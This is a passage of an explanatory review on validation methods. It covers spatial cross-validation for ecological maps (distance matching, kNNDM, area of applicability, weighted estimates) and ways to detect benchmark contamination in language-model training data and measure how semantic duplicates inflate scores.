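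This is a strong objection to using the autocorrelation range as a universal rule. It does not justify trusting the random-split score for central Africa, because the plots there were clustered, and Wadoux and colleagues also found random validation too optimistic for clustered plots. It also does not help an evaluator who cannot draw a random sample because the region is inaccessible or the cases do not exist yet. Mahoney and colleagues defend spatial validation for such situations, including predictions for areas with no representative test data.

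### One model, three scores

Both sides can be right. Suppose, for example, that a forester has plots in several districts about 60 kilometres apart. Each district has several camps about 20 kilometres apart, and the plots around a camp are 2 kilometres apart. The forester uses the one-neighbour formula to predict canopy height at any location from the nearest plot. If r is 40 kilometres, the expected R² at distance h is exp(−2h/40), which is 0.90 at 2 kilometres, 0.37 at 20 and 0.05 at 60.

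The forester wants to map an area in which 40% of the cells are 2 kilometres from the nearest plot, 40% are 20 kilometres away and 20% are 60 kilometres away. If heights vary equally everywhere, the R² for the whole map is the weighted average of the three values:

0.4 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.37 + 0.2 × 0.05 ≈ 0.52.

The same prediction rule gets a different score from each way of splitting the plots.

| Split | Nearest training plot | R² | Use for which the score is right |
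|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 km away for nearly every test plot | 0.90 | Filling gaps around the camps |
| Blocked, holding out whole districts | 60 km away | 0.05 | Mapping a district without plots |
| Distance-matched | 2, 20 or 60 km away, in the map's proportions | 0.52 | This map |

For the third split, the forester tests one plot at a time. In four of every ten tests, all the other plots stay in training. In another four, the forester removes the rest of the test plot's camp from training, and in the remaining two, the rest of its district. A random sample of cells from the map would also give 0.52 on average, but the forester would have to measure those cells in the field.

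### Matching the distances

Mila, Mateu and colleagues (2022), in *Nearest neighbour distance matching leave-one-out cross-validation for map validation*, turned this idea into a general procedure called NNDM. It compares two curves. The first gives, for every distance r, the share of map cells that have a training plot within r. The second gives the same share for test plots during validation. NNDM leaves out one plot at a time for testing and, where necessary, also removes neighbouring plots from training to make the second curve match the first. It does not assume that the test and training plots are independent.

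Because this requires a new model for every plot, it is too slow for large datasets. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, developed a version with k folds:

1. Test whether the training plots are clustered, meaning that they lie closer to each other than the map's cells lie to them. If they are not, use random folds.
2. If they are, group the plots into clusters by their coordinates. Repeat this for up to 100 different numbers of clusters.
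3. Merge each set of clusters into k folds.
4. Calculate the two curves for each candidate and choose the folds that give the closest match.

A few large clusters lead to long distances, as in blocked validation, while many small ones give nearly the same distances as leaving out one plot at a time. The measure of the match is the Wasserstein distance W, the area between the two curves:

W = ∫ |G*(r) − G(r)| dr,

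where G is the curve for the map and G* the curve for validation. It equals the average amount by which the test distances would have to change to reproduce the map's distances. In the forester's random split, all test distances are 2 kilometres. To match the map, 40% of them could stay as they are, 40% would have to grow by 18 kilometres and 20% by 58, so W is 18.8 kilometres. Holding out whole districts gives 39.2 kilometres and holding out camps gives 15.2. Of these three ready-made splits, the method would choose the camps, whose score of 0.37 is still well below 0.52. A low W therefore makes an estimate more credible but does not guarantee it.

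Linnenbrink and colleagues tested this relationship on a simulated variable for the Iberian Peninsula, with 100 training plots in various arrangements. W accounted for 60–73% of the variation in how far the validation score was from the truth. Their method gave reasonably reliable estimates for regular, random and clustered plots, while random folds failed for clustered plots. With 4,000 strongly clustered plots, their method took 1.2 minutes to run, compared with 4.8 days for the original procedure.

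The choice can make a large difference on real data. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, modelled the number of plant species across South America from a few clusters of surveys. The R² was 0.71 in random validation and 0.47 with matched distances. Selecting predictors by the matched score left 5 of the 11 and raised that score to 0.52, which is slightly inflated because they used the same validation to choose the predictors. The random-split score was 0.71 with either set, so it did not show that a simpler model might make a better map.

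### When the target lies beyond the data

*Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) revisits the Amazon experiment to see where each method fails. It uses four arrangements of training plots: spread at random over the whole area, missing from some parts of it, concentrated in clusters, and confined to one region while the map covers another. The experiment was repeated 100 times for each arrangement.

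They treat interpolation and extrapolation as two ends of a continuum, and use W to measure where a map falls on it. This time W compares the distances between training plots with the distances from the map's cells to those plots. W is small when the plots are spread at random, grows as they become more clustered, and is largest when the plots and the map are in different regions.

Random cross-validation suited only the first arrangement. In the first three, spatial blocks put test plots much farther from the training data than the map's cells were, while distance-matched folds gave reliable estimates. In the fourth, every form of cross-validation gave estimates that were too optimistic. This included the distance-matched folds, even though they came much closer to the right distances than random folds did. The new region had conditions absent from the training region, so no rearrangement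 of the available plots could test the model on them.

For such cases they recommend limiting the claim. The area of applicability is the part of a map where the validation score can be expected to hold. As Meyer and colleagues describe it, an analyst works it out as follows:

1. Put all the predictors on a common scale and, if desired, give more weight to those that matter more to the model.
2. For each cell of the map, find the distance to the nearest training point in terms of these predictor values. This is the cell's dissimilarity index.
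3. Calculate the same index for the test points in cross-validation, and use it to set a threshold for how dissimilar a point can be.
4. Exclude the cells above the threshold, because validation did not cover conditions like theirs.

When Linnenbrink and colleagues restricted the Amazon maps in this way, the validation scores were closer to the real accuracy. Random folds produced a much smaller area of applicability than the other methods because they test the model only on points that closely resemble the training data. An analyst who reports the high random-split score should therefore claim it only for that smaller area. However, the index uses only the model's predictors, so it can miss that a region differs from the training data in something nobody measured.

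### Weighting the test results

Test cases can differ from the intended use in difficulty as well as in distance. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (Brenning and Suesse, 2026) considers predictions of nitrogen dioxide pollution at 503 monitoring stations in Germany. Half of the stations are in the most densely populated 2% of the country, and the variance of the prediction errors is three times as high in cities as in the countryside. A map of Germany is mostly countryside, so the average error over the stations overstates the map's error, however the analyst divides the stations into folds.

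Their solution separates two steps that ordinary cross-validation combines. In the first, the analyst generates a wide variety of test cases, for instance by placing buffers of different sizes around the stations. In the second, the analyst averages the errors with weights:

estimated error = Σ wᵢLᵢ, with Σ wᵢ = 1,

where Lᵢ is the squared error in test case i. The weights make the test cases resemble the map. If 30% of the map's cells are more than 50 kilometres from a station, the test cases at such distances receive 30% of the total weight, and the same goes for classes of population density, elevation and so on. In the forester's example, equal numbers of tests at 2, 20 and 60 kilometres, with total weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, would again give an R² of 0.52.

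In simulations, Brenning and Suesse found that matching distances alone removed the bias when the samples were clustered but not when they overrepresented one kind of environment. Weighting by both distance and environment nearly removed the bias in both cases. For the German map, weighting typically lowered the estimated error by 15–35%. The unweighted methods, including the random split, had probably overestimated the error there.

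Weighting the test cases makes the estimate less precise. If a few rural stations represent most of the country, the estimate depends heavily on them. The effective sample size, which here reflects unequal weights and not resemblance between stations, was only 63. The method also fails if part of the intended use has no counterpart among the test cases, because there are no cases to weight more heavily.

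Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*, tested weighting in five European regions where official registers record the crop on every declared parcel, so they knew the true crops. They simulated field teams that sample selectively, for example by staying near roads or skipping small parcels, and gave a crop classifier 1,000 labelled parcels from each simulated campaign. They scored the classifier by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, penalizes both missed and false identifications, and counts each crop class equally. To set the weights, they trained a second classifier to distinguish the labelled parcels from a random sample of all parcels.

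In one run, in the French department of Vaucluse, the labels came mostly from low-lying parcels, which were easier to classify.

| Evaluation in Vaucluse | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Random cross-validation | 0.903 |
| Blocks of 5 by 5 km | 0.887 |
| Weighted estimate | 0.775 |
| True value for the region | 0.769 |

Blocks separated the test parcels from the training parcels, but both came from the low ground. Under the most damaging sampling habit in each region, block validation overestimated the score by up to 0.18 on average, and folds with matched distances were little more accurate in the worst cases. The weighted estimate was off by at most 0.07. Sampling only near roads had almost no harmful effect on the estimates in any of the five regions. Selective sampling distorts the score only if the classifier performs differently on the parcels that the teams leave out.

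For a Kenyan dataset collected with helmet-mounted cameras, the weighted estimate was 0.61, compared with 0.93 in random cross-validation. But the effective sample size was only 20, from 2,478 labels, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 0.82. Trees cover 44% of the region, but too few of the roadside labels were for tree cover.

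## Measuring how close training data lie to benchmark questions

Blocks, buffers and matched distances all depend on a measure of distance, and for text an evaluator has to choose one.

### Degrees of nearness

MBPP is a benchmark of short Python exercises that a beginner could solve. One exercise is to write a function that takes two lists and returns true if they share an element. The table gives training texts at five degrees of closeness to this exercise.

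| Degree of nearness | Training text | What a model could reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | The MBPP question itself | The answer |
| Paraphrase | "Check whether any item occurs in both lists" | The answer |
| Same task in other words | A request for a new list of all the elements that two lists share | The method, plus one simple step |
| Same template | "Return true if two lists have at least three elements in common" | The method, with a small change |
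| Same source or author | Another exercise by the same person, about sorting | Habits of style and difficulty |

Spiesberger and colleagues found the request for a list of shared elements in the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model. A programmer who can produce that list can answer the MBPP question by checking whether the list is empty. Both this request and the paraphrase are semantic duplicates of the question.

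These degrees do not form a single scale. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, ask whether keeping a test secret would have prevented the exposure. Secrecy prevents people from copying, paraphrasing or translating a question. It does not help if the test writers based a clinical genomics question on a published case report that is already in the training data. It also does not prevent coincidences, such as when someone who has never seen MBPP also asks which elements two lists share.

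Training data can also closely match the wording of a test question even when they come from a different source. *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026) examines a set of ancient Egyptian texts that was split by sentence, and all 33 test documents had also supplied training sentences. Removing those documents cut the training data by 28.4%. However, 8 of the 16 test sentences with exact matches still had the same translation in the training data, because offering formulas and medical instructions recur across inscriptions.

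### Matching words

The most common measure is overlap in n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or characters. OpenAI used 13-word sequences to filter the data for GPT-3. The MBPP question about two lists has 18 words and therefore six 13-word sequences. All six contain the word "lists", so a copy that says "arrays" instead shares no 13-gram with the original. Another MBPP question, "Write a function to find the volume of a sphere", has ten words and so contains no 13-gram.

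A more gradual measure is the share of a question's sequences that occur anywhere in the corpus. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, take the set S of all 50-character sequences that start at the beginning of a word, and calculate

η = (number of sequences in S that occur in the corpus) / |S|.

They call a question dirty if η is at least 80% and suspicious if it is between 20% and 80%. If the corpus contains only the copy with "arrays", two of the nine sequences still match, so η is 22% and the question is just barely suspicious. Short questions can produce the opposite error by matching unrelated text. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?", from a test of common sense, matched a line of dialogue on a web page.

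MinHash makes word matching practical for very large collections. It estimates the Jaccard similarity of two texts, J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A and B are their sets of n-grams. A program assigns a pseudo-random number to every n-gram and keeps only the smallest number for each text. Every n-gram in A ∪ B is equally likely to have the smallest number, so the two texts have the same minimum with probability J. The program repeats this with many different numberings and estimates J as the share of minima that match.

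MinHash has the same weakness as the n-grams it is built on. With three-word sequences, replacing "lists" with "arrays" lowers J from 1 to 13/19, or 0.68, which is below a typical threshold of 0.8. J also falls when one text is much longer than the other. A web page with 800 different three-word sequences could include the whole question and still have a J of 16/800, or 0.02.

### Comparing meaning

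An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its developers train it to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The cosine similarity of two texts with vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It can be high for a translation that has no words in common with the original. But it also reflects topic and style, so an easy logic puzzle can be close to a hard one. Two problems with the same solution can be far apart if one is about a binary string and the other about a list of numbers.

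Developers can use a language model to judge whether solving a benchmark question would also solve a training text, or the reverse. Judging every pair would take too much computation, since 1,000 questions and 350 million training texts make 350 billion pairs. Developers therefore shortlist candidates with a measure that takes less computation, and any duplicate that this measure ranks too low is never judged. The model's judgments also depend on how its instructions define a duplicate.

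*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares these approaches on altered benchmark questions. NVIDIA altered every question in GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) in 13 ways and at several strengths, which produced about 14,000 variants. The researchers then mixed the variants with questions from other benchmarks in the same fields. At thresholds that flagged none of the unrelated tasks, word matching recovered 26.3% of the Terminal-Bench variants, embeddings 61.2%, and a judge (Claude Opus 4.6) 87.5%. The next table gives the share of variants that at least one of the three methods recovered.

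| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (verbatim copy) | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Abstraction into a more general problem | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Random removal of words | 67.1% | 55.3% |

Some of the missed variants had lost so much text that they would hardly help a model. The missed abstractions are more worrying, because many duplicates in Olmo 3's training data are similarly far from the original wording.

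### The search of Olmo 3's training data

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data on which it trained Olmo 3, so outsiders can search them. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for duplicates of four benchmarks: MBPP, CodeForces (competitive programming problems), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles solved on a grid) and MuSR (they used its murder mysteries). For the two programming benchmarks, the search had two stages:

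1. They embedded a 1% random sample of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data, about 350 million pieces of text in total. They then calculated the cosine similarity between every benchmark question and every piece.
2. For each question and each of five training datasets, they took the most similar 0.1% of texts and chose 100 of these, either the closest or a random sample. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each was a duplicate, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the ones it flagged.

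A training text counted as a duplicate if it posed the same task or a more general one, or if it supplied the insight needed to solve the test question.

The researchers checked the first judge against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It accepted at least 96% of the pairs with the same task. When the task in the training text was more general than the benchmark question, the judge missed 30.4% of the pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates.

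| Benchmark | Duplicates in Olmo 3's training data |
|---|---|
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates of every question |
| CodeForces | Semantic duplicates of 75.9% of the problems |
| ZebraLogic | Verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles |
| MuSR | None found; the highest cosine similarity was about 0.4 |

The ZebraLogic copies were in the data for reinforcement learning, the last stage of post-training. They included at least 70% of the puzzles with grids of 4 by 4 or larger. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

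Spiesberger and colleagues regard the figures for MBPP and CodeForces as lower bounds, because the judge missed some duplicates and they did not search most of the pretraining data. This is convincing for MBPP, where the closest text alone was a duplicate for about 90% of the questions. It is less certain for CodeForces, because with 100 candidates per problem, a false-positive rate of 1% would give about 63% of the problems at least one false duplicate (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). About twenty hand-labelled pairs per category are too few to rule out such a rate. The second judge should have removed many of these errors, but it was not tested on the hand-labelled pairs. A more cautious figure for CodeForces is 28.4%, the share of problems for which the closest text was a duplicate.

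Few of the duplicates were near-copies. Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort 2,350 confirmed pairs by form, and it classed only 15.3% of the CodeForces pairs and 2.2% of the MBPP pairs as nearly word for word. In 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs, the problem statements differed but the same algorithm solved both. For example, one MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any run of consecutive digits in a binary string. Its duplicate is to find the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. Replacing each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1 turns the first problem into the second.

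Whether this is a flaw in the test depends on its intended use. The algorithm for the largest sum is standard textbook material, and a teacher would want students to recognize where it applies. The MBPP result largely reflects that beginners' exercises are common in any big collection of code. An MBPP score may be a fair guide for someone who needs routine functions, but it is weak evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar problems.

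A model can also learn the wrong answer from a duplicate. The duplicate for the sphere question is a C function that returns only three quarters of the volume, because 4/3 evaluates to 1 in C.

### What published filters remove

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published decontamination methods on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed.

| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
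|---|---|---|
| 50-character match (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-gram overlap (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash (J of at least 0.8) with 13-grams | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These percentages understate how well word matching works on raw web text, because the Olmo team had already decontaminated its data using n-grams, which may have removed many of the easy cases. The test does show that further word matching would remove few of the remaining duplicates.

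Developers have mostly relied on such matching. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed the documentation of nine model releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5, and found only one mention of a semantic filter, for Gemini 2.5, without details. NVIDIA has since described its own filter in full. The filter shortlists training samples by shared n-grams and embeddings, a judge rates how much unfair advantage each would give, and the filter removes the severe cases. It removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of Nemotron's post-training data, which matched 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. A quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, had a match. Some of the matching samples were in Chinese and asked for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator.

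The 6.0% is far below the figures for Olmo 3, but the two searches are not directly comparable. NVIDIA gave its judge only about two dozen candidates per question, did not count mild cases, and used mostly different benchmarks.

### A semivariogram for text

Spiesberger and colleagues grouped 128,408 pairs of test questions and training texts by cosine similarity and calculated the share of duplicates in each group. The resulting curve is the closest thing to a semivariogram for text. The share of duplicates is below 1% for similarities under about 0.35, rises steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and reaches 60–85% above 0.8.

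The similarity of 0.35 corresponds roughly to a semivariogram's range, beyond which plots are uncorrelated. There is also something like a nugget, since 15–40% of the pairs with the highest similarities are not duplicates.

But the two curves measure different kinds of similarity. A semivariogram of canopy height shows how much two plots differ in the quantity the model predicts. The text curve shows how often a judge considers two tasks the same, which need not match how similar a model's errors on them are. A model can fail a question despite having trained on a duplicate, and it can learn something useful from a text that is only related. An equivalent of the correlation ρ(h) would measure how strongly success on one item predicts success on another at each level of similarity. Without it, there is no counterpart to R² = ρ(h)² for converting a training-test distance into an expected score.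 The same paper's finetuning experiments, which compare duplicates with merely similar texts, address part of this gap.

Unlike distances in kilometres, these distances depend on the embedding model, so a threshold chosen for one model may be wrong for another. The curve also does not describe texts in general, because every pair came from the most similar 0.1% for its question.

### Other corpora, open and closed

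Xu and colleagues searched several large text collections, mostly from the web, for exact matches with 24 benchmarks. The table gives the share of dirty questions in DCLM-baseline, a filtered training corpus, and in one unfiltered web crawl from January 2025.

| Benchmark | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 40.1% | 2.7% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 27.7% | 13.5% |
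| MBPP | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| GSM8K | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 10.0% |

Exact matching finds almost no MBPP questions in training data, while the semantic search of Olmo 3's data found duplicates of every one. The two methods were applied to different corpora, but most of the gap must come from the difference in method. For MMLU, even exact matching finds serious contamination. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of the dirty questions across all the benchmarks appeared together with their correct answers.

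The share of matched questions also depends on how much text the researchers search, because searching more text can only add matches. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports 13-gram matches for under 0.3% of the items in nine of twelve benchmarks, but the audit covered at most a million documents from each of four corpora.

Word matching is even less informative for synthetic text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that at most 0.057% of web pages rephrased by language models shared a 10-gram with a benchmark, and calls this negligible. But rephrasing breaks up matching word sequences while leaving any underlying task intact. Synthetic data are now a large part of some training corpora. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes open models trained on about 10 trillion synthetic tokens (words or parts of words), including 259 million programming tasks.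 Among so many tasks, semantic duplicates of simple benchmark exercises seem very likely.

None of this gives a duplicate rate for a closed model. Spiesberger and colleagues expect more semantic duplicates in the leading companies' corpora, which are larger and contain more deliberately reworded text. That is plausible, but the companies may filter more thoroughly than they disclose and may choose different sources.

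Outsiders can test for some kinds of contamination without seeing the training data. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes one method, which compares the probability a model assigns to a benchmark's questions in their published order with the probability it assigns to shuffled orders. If the published order is clearly more probable, that is strong evidence that the model trained on the benchmark file. The method cannot detect paraphrases or questions that entered the training data one at a time. Angulo and colleagues propose that developers publish a contamination record with each score, and they accept "unknown" as an entry. They classify contamination into five types, and none of the 41 documents they audited, which included model releases and evaluation papers, addressed all five.

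## What training on near-duplicates does to capability scores

Researchers measure how much near-duplicates in a training corpus raise a score by training the same model with and without them and testing both versions. Finding the near-duplicates does not by itself show how large the effect is.

### Rephrased test questions

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported an early experiment with copies that word matching could not catch. They had a language model reword every question in a benchmark, and asked for another version whenever a contamination check still matched it to the original. In one GSM8K problem about Janet's ducks, "lay 16 eggs per day" became "produce 16 eggs each day". They then finetuned open models, continuing their training on the small set of reworded questions. All the models in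 the table have 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). HumanEval is a benchmark of Python functions to complete.

| Benchmark | Model | Before | After training on reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama | 36.0% | 81.1% |

GPT-4, a far larger model, scored 67.0% on HumanEval. The gain depended on how closely the copies resembled the test. Training on solutions rewritten in Python added 45 points on HumanEval, but training on solutions translated into C added only 12.

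These figures show how much near-duplicates can raise scores in an extreme case. The finetuning data was only the reworded test, and for MMLU the models went through it 16 times. Every test question had its own near-duplicate in training, so the scores don't show whether the models improved on other questions of the same kind.

### Training on half a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark into two halves, finetuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both halves and on a control benchmark meant to measure a similar ability. If only the seen half improves, the model has probably memorized answers. If the unseen half also improves but the control does not, the result is shallow generalization.

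The researchers made the semantic duplicates differently for each benchmark:

- A MuSR murder mystery is a long story generated from a tree of facts about two suspects. They generated new stories from the same tree, in some cases after changing facts that do not affect the solution.
- For ZebraLogic, they reworded the clues, shuffled them, or replaced whole categories, such as colours with shapes.
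- For MBPP, they reworded the exercises and had a model write alternative Python solutions, which they checked against the benchmark's own tests.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the step-by-step reasoning that Olmo 3 learned from. For comparison, the researchers also finetuned Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate texts in its own corpus that had the highest cosine similarity to the benchmark.

| Benchmark and training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
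|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** (control: TrueDetective) | | | |
| No finetuning | 66.0% | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| New stories from the same trees | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 65.3–68.6% | 25.1–26.7% |
| **ZebraLogic** (control: ARC-Challenge) | | | |
| No finetuning | 36.9% | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
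| Reworded puzzles | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| Reworded, shuffled and with new categories | 28.0% | 28.4% | 50.4% |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 22.9% | – |
| **MBPP** (control: HumanEval) | | | |
| No finetuning | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

On MuSR, scores on both halves rose by about 20 points, whether Olmo 3 trained on exact copies or new stories. So the gain did not come from remembering the answers to particular mysteries. Part of it may come from the teacher that wrote the reasoning, Opus 4.5, which solves 91.6% of these mysteries. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the reasoning instead, Olmo 3 scored about 4 or 5 points lower.

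The comparison with similar texts is also limited for MuSR, because even the closest texts in the searched corpus were not very similar to a MuSR mystery. It shows that ordinary finetuning data does not produce the gain, but other detective puzzles still might.

The results on ZebraLogic were quite different. Training on exact copies raised scores on both halves, though more on the seen half, while semantic duplicates gave little or no gain. Combining all three alterations lowered the score by more than 8 points. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that the altered puzzles and the teacher's reasoning differed too much from the test. But ZebraLogic was poorly suited to the experiment because Olmo 3 had already trained on copies of about half of its puzzles, including many in the supposedly unseen half.

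On MBPP, exact copies mostly led to memorization, raising scores by 16.6 points on the seen half and 2.4 on the unseen half. Semantic duplicates raised scores by 8.7 points on the seen half and 7.2 on the unseen half. They also raised HumanEval scores by nearly 12 points, so this generalization was not shallow. The MBPP results are noisy, however, because each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 4.8. The 7.2-point gain on the unseen half is therefore only 1.5 standard errors from zero, and the experiment cannot clearly separate it from the 2.4-point gain with similar texts.

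That leaves MuSR as the only benchmark on which semantic duplicates produced shallow generalization, and even there the evidence that the gains did not transfer to other benchmarks is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would give about 24%, and a model that close to chance may have improved somewhat without its score showing it. ARC-Challenge, the control for ZebraLogic, consists of science questions, so a flat score there is unsurprising.

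### When dependence spans the whole benchmark

The MuSR result matters for decontamination even if the control is weak. The finetuning data contained no duplicates of the mysteries in the unseen half, so a perfect filter for duplicates of those questions would have removed nothing. If a developer had published a score on that half alone, it would still have been 20 points higher than without the finetuning.

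Removing each question's own duplicates does not remove the dependence between training and test data, because that dependence extends across the entire benchmark. A mystery generated from another tree still has two suspects, the same types of clue and the same reasoning linking them. In the African biomass map, a one-kilometre buffer around a test pixel is similarly too small, because biomass is correlated over 120 kilometres.

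It also undermines a common way of estimating how much contamination has raised a score. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trace the method to GPT-3. The developer uses word matching to sort test questions into clean and dirty ones, then compares the model's accuracy on the two groups. Suppose that a share d of the questions is dirty, and that contamination raises accuracy by g₁ on those questions and by g₂ on the clean ones. If the two groups are otherwise equally difficult, the total inflation is

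d·g₁ + (1 − d)·g₂,

but the comparison reveals only the difference g₁ − g₂. An analyst who treats the clean questions as unaffected estimates the inflation as d(g₁ − g₂), which is too low by exactly g₂. For exact copies of half of MuSR, g₁ is 21.9 points and g₂ is 21.3. The analyst would estimate an inflation of 0.3 points when it is really 21.6.

The error is not always so large, because training on some questions doesn't always raise scores on others. Bordt and colleagues trained a small model on copies of many benchmark questions until it answered over 97% of them correctly. On 10,000 other questions from the same seven benchmarks, it scored 42.2%, compared with 41.9% for a model that had seen no copies. They had first removed questions that closely resembled each other, and the model learned from questions and answers without worked reasoning. The seven benchmarks also cover many different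 facts and everyday situations, whereas MuSR's mysteries all have the same structure. Evaluators therefore need to measure the range of dependence for each benchmark, just as ecologists estimate it separately for each variable.

### Four duplicates per 10,000 examples

In the half-benchmark experiments, the finetuning data consisted only of duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic proportion. Among the 0.1% of corpus texts most similar to an MBPP exercise, about 40% were duplicates of it, so each exercise had about 4 duplicates per 10,000 texts.

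They applied this rate to MuSR. The clean finetuning set had 10,000 ordinary examples. In a second version, they replaced 500 of these with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. In a third, the 500 replacements were exact copies, again four for each mystery. They finetuned three models on each set for ten epochs and sampled 20 answers to every question. The table gives the scores on the other 125 mysteries, which had no duplicates in any version.

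| Model | Before finetuning | Clean set | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 49.8% | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised scores on these unseen mysteries by 10 to 11 points compared with the clean set, a statistically significant gain for all three models. On the seen mysteries, scores rose by 13 to 17 points. Both Qwen models got nearly every seen mystery right after training on exact copies.

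The proportion of duplicates used in training is less natural than the calculation suggests. At 4 per 10,000 for each exercise, duplicates of MBPP's 257 test exercises would make up about a tenth of the corpus, unless many texts duplicate several exercises at once. The rate comes from a benchmark whose exercises are unusually common, though Spiesberger and colleagues call it conservative. For CodeForces, they confirmed 1,150 duplicate pairs for 468 problems, or about 2.5 per problem among up to 500 candidates. For MuSR itself, they found no natural duplicates in the data they searched.

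The rate also describes only the seen mysteries. For the unseen ones, the relevant amount is all 500 murder mysteries, which made up 5% of the training set. The clean set contained none. None of the three conditions used new mysteries that duplicated no test item. Training on 500 of those would probably have helped the unseen half just as much, since a duplicate of one test mystery is a different mystery from all the others.

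The result for Olmo is weaker than the results for the Qwen models. Halfway through finetuning, the Olmo model trained with semantic duplicates and the clean model trained without them both scored about 57% on the unseen mysteries. The clean model then fell to 51.0%, little better than choosing between the two suspects at random, while the model trained with duplicates rose to 62.4%. This is 11 points above the clean model's final score but only 5 points above the clean model's halfway score. The clean Qwen models improved on their starting scores and still finished about 10 points behind the Qwen models trained with duplicates, so a decline in the clean models cannot explain the Qwen results.

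The experiment mainly shows what happens when 5% of a finetuning set resembles one benchmark. Developers could reach that share by generating many synthetic practice problems, without copying any test questions. The experiment provides much weaker evidence about the effect of a few duplicates scattered through trillions of words.

### How models forget test questions

The evidence suggests that scattered copies have small effects that fade. Bordt and colleagues pretrained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters and inserted benchmark questions at random positions in the training data. When trained on the Chinchilla amount of text, a well-known guideline of about 20 tokens per parameter, their largest model scored 52.1% on held-out questions, 67.6% on questions that had appeared four times and 82.3% on those that had appeared twelve times.

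The advantage disappeared with more fresh text. A model with 124 million parameters gained nothing measurable from twelve copies when it trained on 15 times the Chinchilla amount. In another run, the researchers inserted up to 144 copies of each question early in training. After the model trained on new text equal to five times the Chinchilla amount, it did no better on those questions than on others. Many modern models train on well over five times the Chinchilla amount in total.

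Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard feature of training that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If γᵢ is the learning rate at step i and λ is the strength of the decay, an update made at step s retains the following share of its direct contribution at step t:

w = (1 − γₛ₊₁λ)(1 − γₛ₊₂λ) … (1 − γₜλ).

With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, this share falls to about 5% after 100,000 steps. The models forgot the inserted questions even faster than this formula predicts. Using the same calculation, Bordt and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 405B, a very large model from Meta, had probably forgotten the first tenth of its training data by the end of training. This is an extrapolation, since they could not repeat a training run of that size.

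Researchers tested forgetting on OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute. Training on four copies of each question in four benchmarks raised its scores by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain was gone.

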